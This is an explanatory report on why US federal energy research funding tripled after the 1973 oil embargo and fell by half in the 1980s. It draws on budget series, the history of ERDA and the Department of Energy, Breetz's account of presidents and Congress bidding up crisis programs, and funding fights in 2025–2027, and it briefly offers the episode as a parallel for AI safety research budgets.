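# The 1970s Surge in US Energy Research Funding and Its Collapse

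## The oil shocks and the energy agencies they produced

In the six years after the Arab oil embargo of October 1973, the United States government roughly tripled its inflation-adjusted spending on energy research, which here includes everything from laboratory science to the first full-scale plants. It then cut that spending by about half during the 1980s. The increase coincided with two jumps in the price of oil, in 1973–74 and 1979–80. The cuts began under a new administration in 1981, before oil prices collapsed in 1986.

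Crisis funding is money that a government grants in sudden alarm and may withdraw when the alarm fades. Historians and economists have followed the results of the energy programs for decades, which makes the programs useful to younger fields whose budgets also depend on public alarm. One such field is AI safety research, the work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse.

### Before the embargo

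The federal government had bureaus for particular fuels long before it had an energy policy. Fehner and Holl (1994), in *The Department of Energy, 1977-1994*, describe a government that brokered among interests and left long-range planning to private industry and local authorities. The Office of Coal Research and the Office of Oil and Gas were both in the Department of the Interior but worked almost independently of each other.

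In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb program, tried to make nuclear reactors commercial. This was the largest federal energy project of the period. The Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018) puts federal spending on nuclear energy research between 1948 and 1977 at about $51.6 billion in 2016 dollars, compared with $17.1 billion for coal, oil and gas together. Solar, wind and energy efficiency received almost no federal research money until the early 1970s. Even coal, the country's most abundant fuel, received only $167.2 million a year for research in late 1973, almost twice the previous year's figure, according to Time's *Energy Alternatives to Oil*.

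President Richard Nixon began warning Congress about energy in June 1971, after a series of power shortages, and asked for a single department to manage it. Congress did little, which Fehner and Holl attribute mostly to the public seeing the shortages as temporary or local. On June 29, 1973, more than three months before the Arab oil embargo, Nixon announced $10 billion for energy research over five years. According to a document from that year, published by the U.S. Department of State, this was roughly a 70 percent increase over earlier projections. The White House had therefore planned part of the surge before the embargo, although the plan did not itself provide the money.

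### The embargo and Project Independence

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, the Organization of Arab Petroleum Exporting Countries declared its embargo on October 17. The embargo lasted until March 1974. A separate decision to raise the price of oil did most of the economic harm. According to Resources' *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective*, the embargo was a selective and largely symbolic political act, while the price increase was a collective decision by the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a wider group of producers.

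The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Refiner Acquisition Costs, 1968-2011* (2012) lists what American refiners paid per barrel. Imported crude averaged $4.08 in 1973 and $12.52 in 1974. Adjusted for inflation, in 2005 dollars, the price rose from $14.50 to $40.80. The real price in 1974 was more than triple that of 1972, the last calm year. Federal controls held down the price of domestic crude, so the average price refiners paid for all crude, imported and domestic, only about doubled in real terms.

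Nixon (1973), in *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, told Americans that petroleum supplies that winter would fall at least 10 percent short of demand, and perhaps 17 percent. He asked them to lower their thermostats by six degrees and announced Project Independence, a pledge that by 1980 the country would be able to meet its energy needs from its own resources. He modeled it on the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon landings, and promised to spend far more than the bomb had cost. That was an easy promise to make in nominal dollars, since Fehner and Holl put the Manhattan Project's spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but a wartime dollar bought much more than a 1973 one.

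The comparison with the atomic bomb and the moon landing was poor in an important respect, because the government was the only customer for those projects and could declare success on technical grounds. A plant that turns coal into liquid fuel has to compete with oil at whatever price oil sells for that year. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001) records that the goal of independence soon proved impractical. Cutting oil imports nevertheless remained a central aim of federal policy into the 1980s.

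Americans were alarmed, but they did not agree about the problem. In a Gallup poll of January 1974, which Fehner and Holl cite, 25 percent blamed the oil companies for the shortages, 23 percent the federal government and 19 percent Nixon or his administration. Only 7 percent blamed the Arab nations, and almost nobody thought the world was running short of petroleum. People in gasoline lines wanted the lines to end, which does not mean they wanted a research program with results due in 2000.

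### From three agencies to one department

Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, submitted a plan for a larger program on December 1, 1973. Her report, *Nation's energy future*, drew on 282 consultants from outside government and proposed a five-year federal program and a research budget for the coming fiscal year. Creating the new agencies took longer. Buck (1982), in *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration*, blames the delay on the Watergate scandal and on quarrels among congressional committees over the agencies' size and structure.

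Nixon signed a law in May 1974 that created the Federal Energy Administration, which ran fuel allocation. After he resigned in August, Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11. The act abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved its research into the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). ERDA opened on January 19, 1975, with 7,222 transferred employees and an estimated budget of $3.6 billion. It also took in coal research from Interior, solar heating and geothermal projects from the National Science Foundation and work on car engines from the Environmental Protection Agency.

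ERDA had inherited nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and particle physics along with energy, so its total budget overstates its spending on energy research. In *An Analysis of the Carter Administration's FY 1978 ERDA Budget to Congress*, Cochran (1977) calculated that energy research made up $3.1 billion of the $6.4 billion proposed for the agency in fiscal 1978, or about half.

ERDA's first administrator, Robert Seamans, sent Congress a national energy plan in June 1975. In Buck's account, Seamans wanted to explore every promising source of energy because he blamed the crisis on a lack of good choices. But he was also in a great hurry, which fit awkwardly with exploring so many options. Earlier shifts from one fuel to another had taken about sixty years, and he thought the country had to make this one in half the time.

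The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) lasted less than three years. President Jimmy Carter signed the act creating the Department of Energy on August 4, 1977, and the department opened on October 1, absorbing ERDA, the Federal Energy Administration and many smaller offices. Buck notes that ERDA had needed more than a year to turn the parts it inherited into a working organization, so its staff had little time to work in a stable agency before the next merger.

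### The second shock and the price collapse

Between the two shocks, the nominal price of imported oil rose from $12.52 in 1974 to $14.57 in 1978. General prices rose faster, so the price of oil in 2005 dollars fell from $40.80 to $36.03.

The Shah of Iran fled his country in January 1979, Iranian exports stopped, and a world shortage followed. According to the monthly series *U.S. Crude Oil Imported Acquisition Cost by Refiners*, refiners paid $15.50 a barrel for imported crude that January, $28.91 in December and $39.00 in February 1981. In July 1979 Carter proposed a ten-year, $88 billion effort to make synthetic substitutes for oil and gas from coal and shale. Congress set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation the following year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary's Annual Report to Congress* (1980) argued that the country would have to restrain demand and expand supply "for many decades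 ahead".

Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on abolishing the Department of Energy. He said that free enterprise would do a better job and that the department had not "produced a quart of oil or a lump of coal" (Fehner 1998, *The U.S. Department of Energy and the Cold War*). The department survived, but its purpose changed. According to the National Research Council, the new administration trusted markets to balance supply and demand, steered federal money toward long-term research and proposed drastic budget cuts. Congress rejected the deepest cuts.

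Oil was near its peak price when Reagan took office. Imported crude averaged $70.88 in 2005 dollars in 1981, three cents less than the year before. The price then fell for four years and roughly halved in 1986. The National Research Council attributes OPEC's weaker hold by 1985 to more efficient energy use and important new finds of oil and gas. Even after the collapse, imported oil cost about 50 percent more in real terms than it had in 1973, and it did not fall below the 1973 level until 1998.

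The U.S. Energy Information Administration's annual averages for imported crude at each turn are as follows.

| Year | Turn | Dollars of the day | 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Last full year before the embargo | 3.22 | 12.08 |
| 1973 | Embargo; Project Independence | 4.08 | 14.50 |
| 1974 | First full year of high prices | 12.52 | 40.80 |
| 1975 | ERDA opens | 13.93 | 41.47 |
| 1977 | Department of Energy opens | 14.53 | 38.46 |
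| 1979 | Iranian revolution | 21.67 | 49.48 |
| 1980 | Real-price peak | 33.89 | 70.91 |
| 1981 | Reagan takes office | 37.05 | 70.88 |
| 1985 | Last year before the collapse | 26.99 | 43.80 |
| 1986 | Price collapse | 14.00 | 22.23 |

### Research, development and demonstration

Research is the search for knowledge, such as how a material absorbs sunlight or what happens to coal under pressure. Development turns that knowledge into working equipment, usually at small scale. A demonstration project is a plant at or near commercial size, built to show whether the technology runs reliably and what it costs.

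ERDA's work on solar thermal power, which concentrates sunlight to make heat and then electricity, illustrates the steps from development to demonstration. Buck describes two development projects: a five-megawatt test facility in Albuquerque, where engineers could work on design problems, and a ten-megawatt pilot plant near Barstow, California. The first true demonstration would have been a plant of about 100 megawatts, large enough to supplement a utility's fossil and nuclear stations. Solar heating for buildings moved faster because the commercial unit is small. By April 1976 ERDA had chosen buildings in twenty-two states and the Virgin Islands to show that the systems were practical, including schools, hotels and fire stations.

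The case for public money differs between basic research and development. Companies do too little basic research because they cannot keep most of the results to themselves, and economists of most persuasions accept a government role. In development, the obstacles are more often the long wait for a return and the size of the investment at risk, particularly when the return depends on an oil price that no company controls. Security is another argument for public funding, because a country benefits from being less exposed to an embargo, but customers do not pay extra for that at the pump.

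People disagree about whether the government should fund demonstration plants. The company that builds the first plant pays for its mistakes while competitors learn from them for free, which is a reason for the public to share the cost. But a company that expects a plant to be profitable has good reason to build it without help, and if no company will, the government may spend a great deal only to show that the plant is unprofitable. ERDA's 1975 plan tried to resolve this by limiting the government to efforts that industry could not initiate. The rule leaves room for argument, since a company that wants a subsidy will say it cannot go first, whether or not that is true. The Reagan administration limited federal support to much earlier stages of development, and large demonstrations almost disappeared from the federal program.

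### How Congress grants money

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of law involved in funding a federal program. An authorization creates or continues a program and may set a ceiling on its funding, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency commit money and make payments, usually for a single fiscal year. Large round numbers from the 1970s therefore need careful reading. One version of the 1974 bill on nonnuclear energy research, in the files of the Ford Library, called for a ten-year program of at least $20 billion, but that wording did not itself provide any money.

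If Congress had authorized up to $100 million a year for a solar program but appropriated $60 million in 1974, the agency could have committed only $60 million. If Congress had appropriated $60 million again in 1980, that sum would have bought only what about $39 million bought in 1974, according to the price index used for the table above. The program would have shrunk by more than a third with no change in its cash budget. Constant dollars correct for this by restating every sum in the prices of one chosen year. Inflation was so high in the 1970s that comparisons of budgets across the decade mean little without them.

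### What the money may have done

Crisis funding may waste money if a government in a hurry commits to full-scale plants before anybody knows which technology deserves one, then abandons them and disperses the trained staff when oil gets cheap. But it may also start valuable work, because some technologies need decades of development and a legislature may be willing to begin paying for them only when it is frightened. The useful results could then arrive long after the appropriations had ended, possibly in private hands or in another country.

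Both answers may be right about different projects. The same year's appropriations could fund a coal plant and a solar-cell laboratory with quite different results, so a single verdict on the total spending would obscure those differences.

The program's successes cannot automatically be credited to federal funding, because high oil prices were also pushing companies toward new technology. By the National Research Council's figures, direct federal money made up only about a third of the nation's spending on energy research from 1978 to 1999. Some of the advances it paid for would have happened anyway, perhaps later.

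## What the budget records show

In *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D*, Dooley (2008) compiled annual federal spending on energy research from 1961 to 2008. In 2005 dollars, the total tripled from $2.45 billion in 1974 to $7.47 billion in 1980, then fell to $6.64 billion in 1981 and $3.15 billion by 1988. Spending grew about 20 percent a year from 1974 to 1980 and shrank about 10 percent a year from 1981 to 1988. In 1988 it was 58 percent below its 1980 level but still higher than in 1974.

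The surge looks larger when the figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Congress's audit agency, GAO (1990), reports that funding rose from $622 million in 1973 to about $4.7 billion in fiscal 1981, nearly an eightfold increase. Most of the difference from Dooley's figure, a tripling, is due to inflation and GAO's earlier starting year.

Energy also took more than 10 percent of all federal research money from 1977 to 1981, compared with about 1 percent from the mid-1990s to 2008. *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D* reports total federal spending on energy research of nearly $172 billion from 1961 to 2008. The government spent almost a quarter of that in the seven years from 1974 to 1980.

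### Why the totals differ

In the Congressional Research Service's series, funding measured in 2016 dollars peaks a year earlier, at about $8.6 billion in fiscal 1979, and falls 77 percent, to about $2.0 billion a year in the late 1990s.

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. Dooley includes basic energy science, such as research on materials and chemistry, and some small programs outside the Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service counts only the department's technology programs, which cover nuclear, fossil and renewable energy, efficiency, and electric systems. Basic science fared much better than those programs in the 1980s, so leaving it out makes the fall look deeper. The Congressional Research Service's low point also comes about a decade after Dooley's 1988 figure.

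The two series also use different price bases, and the same appropriation is a larger number in 2016 dollars than in 2005 dollars. Dooley's wider coverage raises his totals, but his use of 2005 dollars lowers them. The two peaks are only about a billion dollars apart partly because these effects offset each other, so subtracting one peak from the other would not give the cost of basic science.

In fiscal 1998 the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, reclassified the department's basic energy programs as "general science". This would look like a sudden cut to anyone following only the budget line labeled energy, so Dooley kept the programs in his series.

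Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?* uses a Tufts University database and also leaves basic science out of its main comparison. It puts spending at $9.9 billion in 1978 and $1.9 billion in 1998, in 2020 dollars, a fall of about 80 percent. This is close to the Congressional Research Service's result, but both tallies use the department's own budgets, so their agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic.

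Dooley's series and the Congressional Research Service's both peak before Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981. Fiscal 1980 ended in September 1980, and fiscal 1981 began under Jimmy Carter. Most of the decline came under Reagan.

### The surge and the cuts by field

In the 1960s, nuclear energy received more than 70 percent of federal energy research money. After the embargo, the government increased funding for the other fields from very low levels, according to Dooley's figures.

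| Field | Before the surge (millions of 2005 dollars) | Late 1970s (millions of 2005 dollars) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 143 (1974) | 1,410 (1979) | 10 times |
| Renewables | 32 (1974) | 1,360 (1979) | 42 times |
| Efficiency | 29 (1974) | 511 (1979) | 18 times |
| Breeder reactor (nearly $16 billion in total, 1968–85) | 643 (1973) | 1,690 (1977) | 2.6 times |

Comparing budgets by multiples exaggerates the gains of fields that started with almost nothing. The annual budget for the breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, less than tripled, but it rose by about $1 billion, twice as much as the budget for efficiency. Renewables gained slightly more than fossil energy by Dooley's figures, although he writes that fossil energy had the largest absolute gain. Fossil fuels, renewables and efficiency together received about $3.3 billion in 1979, more than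 the whole federal program had cost five years earlier.

A good deal of this money went to a few large projects. The breeder's $16 billion was about 9 percent of all federal spending on energy research from 1961 to 2008. The government also spent about $4 billion on a synthetic fuels program between 1970 and 1984, and about $2 billion on large solar demonstrations from 1978 to 1982.

The best breakdown of the decline is in the American Physical Society's *R&D Priorities Within the Department of Energy* (1996), which excludes basic science and gives averages in 1996 dollars. Applied energy research averaged $6.3 billion a year in fiscal 1978–81 and $2.6 billion in 1982–90, a fall of 59 percent. Renewables lost 80 percent, fossil fuels 73 percent (not counting a new clean coal program), efficiency 67 percent, nuclear fission 55 percent and nuclear fusion 24 percent. The newer programs, which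 had grown fastest, mostly lost the largest share, while the nuclear programs, which predated the embargo, kept more of their funding.

### Basic science during the cuts

GAO found that funding for the Department of Energy's basic research programs rose from $694.8 million in fiscal 1980 to about $1.7 billion in fiscal 1990, an increase of roughly half after adjusting for inflation. Over the same decade, funding for the fossil, nuclear, renewable and efficiency programs fell from $3.1 billion to about $1.6 billion, a drop of about two thirds after inflation.

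The auditors also sorted the civilian energy budget by stage of work. Before adjusting for inflation, basic research nearly tripled, applied research rose 17 percent, and development, the stage closest to a working plant, fell 39 percent. Prices rose by more than half over the decade, so applied research also shrank in real terms.

But much of the growth in basic research had little to do with energy. Of the $1.7 billion in 1990, about $1.1 billion was for studying the fundamental forces of nature through high energy physics, nuclear physics and the Superconducting Supercollider, a giant particle accelerator.

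According to Dooley, basic energy science rose from about 20 percent of federal energy research at the start of the 1980s cuts to nearly 40 percent by the end. Applying those rounded shares to his totals for 1981 and 1988 gives about $1.3 billion for basic science in both years, while applied work fell from about $5.3 billion to $1.9 billion. So it is safe to say that the government spared basic science, but there is less support for the claim that it greatly expanded basic research on energy during the cuts. Dooley does find later growth in basic science, which made up nearly half of the federal total by 1995 and close to 60 percent in some later years.

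"Collapse" fairly describes what happened to applied research and demonstration projects, but it fits the energy research budget as a whole less well and the Department of Energy's total budget not at all. According to the American Physical Society, presidents requested $15.6 billion for the department in fiscal 1980 and $18.5 billion in fiscal 1995, both in 1995 dollars. Energy research made up 45 percent of the first request and 18 percent of the second. Nuclear weapons took a much larger share in the 1980s, as did cleanup of the weapons sites in the 1990s.

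### Company research fell too

*The Rise and Decline of U.S. Private Sector Investments in Energy R&D* (Dooley, 2010) compiles private companies' spending on energy research from two surveys, one of more than 20,000 firms and the other of about two dozen of the largest oil and gas companies. Spending peaked in 1980–82 at $3.7 billion to $6.7 billion a year in 2010 dollars, depending on the survey. By 1999 it had fallen by at least half in both surveys, to between $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion.

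Companies cut their own research during the same two decades instead of taking over the work that the Reagan administration had left to them, and by 2010 they had restored only part of it. Oil and gas research dominates both surveys, and company spending peaked when the price of oil did.

According to the American Physical Society, industry spent about $3 billion on energy research in 1993, and the Department of Energy spent about $2.4 billion. Spending on all US energy research, public and private, equaled about 1.1 percent of what Americans spent on energy that year.

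### Later swings

Concern about acid rain led to a smaller boom in funding. Between 1988 and 1995 the Department of Energy spent just over $3 billion, in 2005 dollars, on plants to demonstrate cleaner ways of burning coal, though appropriations for them were falling fast by 1993. Funding for the department's energy technologies then stayed near its low until the end of the decade.

The next big increase came in 2009, when the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act produced a one-year spike of $13 billion in 2016 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service, well above the 1979 peak. Congress was trying to stimulate the economy during a recession, and it did not make the higher level permanent. By fiscal 2018 funding was nearly $4.5 billion, about half its 1979 level.

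Congress then passed two much larger laws, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The yearly amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026) add up to about $62 billion for the Department of Energy over five years from the first law and $35 billion from the second.

Most of this money was not for research, so it is not directly comparable to Dooley's totals. The 2022 law, for instance, included $8.8 billion for home energy rebates and billions more to support loans. The 2021 law did bring back large demonstration projects, with about $16 billion for the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in fiscal years 2023 through 2026.

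Both laws provided money for several years at once, so programs depended less on the annual budget fight, but Congress could still take back whatever the department had not committed. In July 2025 it rescinded all the uncommitted money in seven of the 2022 law's energy programs, including the one for advanced industrial plants.

### Requests and appropriations in 2025 and 2026

GAO found that from fiscal 1983 to 1990, Congress generally gave the energy technology programs more than the administration requested, but not enough to restore their 1981 and 1982 budgets. For fiscal 1983, the administration requested no money for research on efficiency in transportation, industry and buildings, but Congress funded all three at reduced levels.

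The Trump administration similarly requested about $0.9 billion in fiscal 2026 for the Department of Energy's renewables and efficiency account, which had received $3.46 billion the year before. A comparison by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the request as $888 million, while one by the Congressional Research Service lists it as $903 million. The account also pays for work other than research, including help with weatherproofing low-income homes.

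Congress passed its own version in January 2026, and observers described the result very differently. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Congress Cuts Dept of Energy Dollars Shifts IIJA Funding* reports a loss of $1.5 billion, nearly half the account. E&E News' *What the spending 'minibus' means for DOE, Energy Star* calls it a 10 percent reduction. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies* presents it as $2.2 billion more than the request.

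Congress appropriated $1.95 billion in new money and redirected unspent money from the 2021 law to the program, bringing the total to about $3.1 billion. The new money is the better guide to how long the program can last, because Congress can redirect unspent money only once.

The Federation of American Scientists' *One Year into the Trump Administration* reports that Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed eliminations but cut solar research by 31 percent and wind research by 27 percent. Congress also moved $3.1 billion of earlier funding to nuclear reactor demonstration projects, according to Nuclear News' *Congress passes new nuclear funding* (2026). Part of the change was a shift from renewables to reactors, unlike in 1981, when applied energy research as a whole lost favor.

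The request for fiscal 2027 followed in April 2026. The table compares it with the regular appropriations for the two previous years, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. ARPA-E is the department's agency for high-risk energy research, and the Office of Science funds basic research.

| Account | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables and efficiency | 3,460 | 1,950 | 1,122 |
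| ARPA-E | 460 | 350 | 200 |
| Office of Science | 8,240 | 8,250 | 7,139 |

The 2026 appropriations followed the pattern of the 1980s, with deep cuts to applied work and a steady budget for basic science. The 2027 request departs from that pattern because it would also cut the Office of Science by 13 percent, whereas the Reagan administration favored basic research in its requests.

The administration requested no money for wind, solar and hydrogen research, which had received $480 million in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee agreed to end the wind and solar money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), but proposed $1.85 billion for the renewables and efficiency office, which the department had by then renamed. That was about the same as the comparable new money for 2026. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Energy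 and Water Development* (2026) calls the House proposal a 40 percent cut, evidently because its baseline includes money Congress had transferred to the office from the 2021 law.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft on November 12. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* puts the draft at $54.2 billion for the Department of Energy, but that includes nuclear weapons, so it gives little idea of the research budget. None of these proposals was law by late November. A stopgap measure was funding the government at largely 2026 levels until December 11, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), and the Senate had not passed any of its regular spending bills for 2027. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that month that negotiations had stalled.

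### Spending and results

Dooley calls research spending "an important but limited input measure". A budget can show that the government wanted a technology and how long it kept funding it, but not whether the money produced anything useful.

GAO counted 41 major demonstration projects from the mid-1970s to 1990. The department had completed nine, 17 were still going, and 15 had ended early. Ten of those 15 ended because the Reagan administration had decided not to fund demonstrations. Whether a project was completed does not establish whether its technology worked.

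The 2009 stimulus included $1 billion for FutureGen, a plan to fit a closed coal plant in Illinois with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. The project ran into rising costs, lawsuits and doubts about private funding. According to Visualizing Energy, the Department of Energy stopped paying in 2015 because too little time remained to finish before the stimulus law's deadline.

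## How public alarm became energy budgets, and why the budgets fell

During the oil crises of the 1970s, Americans wanted cheaper gasoline and an end to the lines at the pump. Presidents proposed, among other things, enormous plans to make oil and gas from coal and shale. The plants would take years to build, and the fuel was likely to cost more than the oil it replaced.

*Fueled by Crisis*, Breetz's 2013 doctoral thesis at MIT, traced how politicians arrived at three such programs. She used the papers of the Ford and Carter administrations, ExxonMobil and two environmental groups, along with about 90 interviews. She began by studying how lobbies influence energy policy, but changed course after lobbyists told her the biggest programs had surprised them as much as anyone.

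### Bidding up and signing on

Breetz calls the first part of her explanation "bidding up". An oil shock puts politicians under pressure to act, and Congress starts with a fairly modest bill. The president then proposes something many times larger. If voters are still frightened, Congress matches or exceeds the president's figure, because few legislators want to explain at the next election why they did less. Committees also compete. The number of congressional subcommittees with "energy" in their names rose from three in 1973 to nine in 1975.

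The president's figure tends to be unrealistic because of who writes the proposal. In all three of Breetz's cases, the White House skipped the usual consultation among agencies and gave the job to small groups of its own staff, mostly lawyers and economists with little background in energy. Voters wanted action but had few views about what kind. In June 1979 Eliot Cutler, a White House budget official, warned colleagues that in Congress "any answer is an attractive one - even if it's wrong".

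In the second part, "signing on", interest groups come in after the president has named a figure and bargain over details. They rarely change the figure and sometimes unintentionally make it more credible. Oil companies opposed the 1979 synthetic fuels program by saying they could do the work without government help. In doing so, they also assured Congress that the technology was ready, although nobody had yet made these fuels commercially in the United States.

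Some of this rivalry already existed in 1973. Breetz cites the historian Neil de Marchi, who thought Nixon's pledge of self-sufficiency by 1980 was partly a response to Senator Henry Jackson. Jackson had proposed spending $20 billion to reach that goal by 1983.

### The synthetic fuels bids of 1979

Jimmy Carter had shown little interest in synthetic fuels before 1979. In the spring of 1978, the Department of Energy wanted $192 million for them in the next fiscal year. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger argued that a small request would tempt Congress to add to it, while the White House budget office argued that a large one would. Carter wrote on Schlesinger's memo that he could "see no need for increases now", and the administration decided against additional money that year for the coal plants in question.

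Iran's oil exports stopped at the end of December 1978. Other producers made up much of the loss, and world crude supply in the first quarter of 1979 was about 5 percent below normal. Drivers made the shortage worse by topping up their tanks. Carter asked for voluntary conservation, then for a standby plan to ration gasoline, which the House voted down in May by 246 to 159. He also announced that he would gradually lift price controls on oil and asked Congress to tax the oil companies' resulting windfall. By early summer there were gas lines and truckers' strikes, and Congress had turned to synthetic fuels.

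| Date | Proposal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1979 | House Banking Committee | $2 billion |
| May–June 1979 | Full House | $3 billion |
| May–June 1979 | Senate committee plan | $5 billion |
| July 15, 1979 | Carter | $88 billion |
| After Carter's speech | Senate Banking Committee's alternative | $4 billion |
| 1980 | Energy Security Act | $20 billion at first, up to $68 billion later |

Carter's figure was larger than the combined cost of the atomic bomb and the moon landings, even after adjusting for inflation. White House and Treasury staff drafted the proposal in a hurry, although they had spent months considering a corporation to finance liquid fuels.

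Besides competing with Congress, the Carter administration wanted to pass the windfall tax. The tax would fund the corporation, and a popular use for the money helped the administration win support for the tax. Carter had tried and failed to get a similar oil tax through Congress in 1977 and 1978.

In *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), Milton Copulos, an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, blamed the Senate for the jump from $3 billion to $88 billion. Breetz's account is more convincing, because Carter had announced the larger figure before the Senate settled on a bill.

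But Copulos points out that the later program offered more kinds of support as well as more money, so the change was greater than the two sums suggest. The House bill offered purchase commitments and price guarantees, which are promises to pay producers the difference between a fixed price and the market price. If oil stayed expensive, those guarantees might cost the government nothing. The later program could also subsidize construction and even build government-owned plants.

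Even so, Congress kept Carter's headline figure but put off the decision on more than three quarters of the money. In *A Billion Here, A Billion There*, a legal review of the 1980 act, Contratto explains that the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation could use up to $20 billion at first, including anything spent on an interim program. It could ask for up to $68 billion more only after Congress had approved a production strategy, due in June 1984.

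The act's production goals were less cautious, equivalent to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. A federal task force that studied the same question in 1975 had recommended starting with a program of 350,000 barrels a day by 1985, and thought 1.75 million by that date might be impossible.

To win votes, congressional leaders added money for conservation, solar energy and geothermal energy. The final act also included an acid rain program and a study of carbon dioxide. Some fields benefited from the alarm about oil only because their supporters in Congress had votes to trade.

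### Ford's $100 billion proposal

In 1975 Gerald Ford had proposed a similar corporation, the Energy Independence Authority, and Congress had ignored it. The idea began that February, when Richard Parsons, a 26-year-old on Vice President Nelson Rockefeller's staff, outlined a corporation that could borrow up to $200 billion. Rockefeller and a consultant raised the total to $220 billion over dinner in May, then halved it after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve. In August the head of the Federal Energy Administration suggested $75 billion, and Rockefeller replied that $100 billion would be a reasonable compromise. Breetz found little analysis behind these figures.

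Rockefeller repeatedly warned Ford that Jackson and other senators were about to announce plans of their own. Ford's economic advisers strongly opposed the plan. Treasury Secretary William Simon wrote fourteen pages against it, and Alan Greenspan, then the president's chief economist, thought its main virtue was its political appeal. Ford announced it anyway on September 22, 1975, to a cheering audience of trade unionists.

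Congress did almost nothing with the bill. The Senate Banking Committee held four days of hearings the following spring but never sent it to the full Senate. In 1976 Congress also turned down much smaller packages of support for synthetic fuels, worth $11 billion, $6 billion and $3.5 billion.

Breetz attributes the failure to timing. The gas lines were gone, and in polls from late 1975, more than 70 percent of Americans no longer considered energy a serious problem. Yet imported oil cost about as much in real terms in 1975 as in 1974. Shortages and sudden price increases seem to have alarmed people more than expensive oil did, and people got used to the new price fairly quickly.

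The comparison between Ford and Carter is helpful but imperfect, because Ford's bill might have failed even during a panic. Ford was an unelected Republican facing a Democratic Congress, while Carter's party controlled both houses. ERDA had opened only in January 1975, so Congress had little interest in creating another large energy agency.

Breetz's third case shows the same pattern outside the 1970s. In 2007, with oil prices rising again, George W. Bush proposed that the country use 35 billion gallons of alternative fuels a year within ten years. Congress raised the figure to 36 billion gallons and allowed fifteen years. It also removed a provision that would have let fuel companies pay a dollar a gallon instead of complying. Regulators later had to cut the mandate's requirement for ethanol made from woody plants and grasses by as much as 97 percent because hardly anyone could make the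 fuel commercially.

Three cases are a small base for a theory, particularly one derived from those same cases. Breetz chose the largest alternative fuel programs she could find, which leaves out any oil crisis that produced a modest bill or none. She added Ford's proposal late in her research and interviewed one person about it, compared with 20 for the synthetic fuels program and 62 for the biofuels mandate. Dated memos and drafts are good evidence of who proposed what, and they support her claim that the $88 billion came from the White House, not a lobby. But they can't show how often public alarm leads to a bidding war.

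### Whether anyone had been waiting for the crisis

Political scientists usually credit sudden policy changes to people who already wanted them. John Kingdon argued that these people, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, keep a favored solution ready until a crisis or an election lets them attach it to a problem politicians care about. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that specialists quietly control most policies for long periods, until their opponents redefine the issue and draw in new groups, the president, and the rest of Congress.

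Breetz thinks neither theory fits her cases. The drafters were newcomers to energy, and the industries that stood to gain were wary. Coal companies worried about disrupting their own market and supported the 1979 program mainly to avoid offending friends in Congress. Baumgartner and Jones also expected waves of public criticism to weaken or break up institutions, but public anger in the 1970s was followed by the creation of several new ones.

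Breetz's case against Kingdon is weaker for Ford's proposal than for Carter's. Rockefeller's think tank had recommended a government finance corporation for energy in December 1974, before his staff worked out the details, and he promoted it long after everyone else had lost interest. He sounds a lot like a policy entrepreneur. Breetz answers that he came from outside the circle of energy specialists, which is true, but Kingdon's entrepreneurs can be politicians.

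*Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* (1986), an article on the same synthetic fuels program, describes many public and private groups that had long wanted a law to commercialize these fuels. The two accounts are compatible if those groups wanted subsidies but had never imagined an $88 billion corporation. Lobbying would then explain why politicians chose synthetic fuels, and bidding up would explain the size of the program.

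In a 1972 essay on the environment, written before the embargo, the economist Anthony Downs described how public concern typically rises and falls. In his "issue-attention cycle", people discover a problem with alarm and are confident they can solve it, then gradually realize how much a solution would cost and lose interest. This fits the 18 months after the embargo quite well. Downs also expected the agencies and programs founded at the height of public interest to outlive it, which matters for the research budget.

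### Research budgets grew after the alarm faded

Breetz explains three very large promises, one of which Congress never passed. The research budget tripled through a different process, yearly appropriations, and much of the increase came when few people were worried.

By Dooley's figures, federal spending on energy research more than doubled in real terms between 1973 and 1976, then nearly doubled again by 1980. The second increase began after polls had found that most Americans no longer considered energy a serious problem, and only the last part of it coincided with the Iranian crisis.

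The second oil shock led to Carter's $88 billion proposal, but it did not cause the fiscal 1979 peak in the Congressional Research Service's series. That fiscal year began in October 1978, before Iran's exports stopped, and Schlesinger and the White House budget office had argued over its budget request in the spring of 1978.

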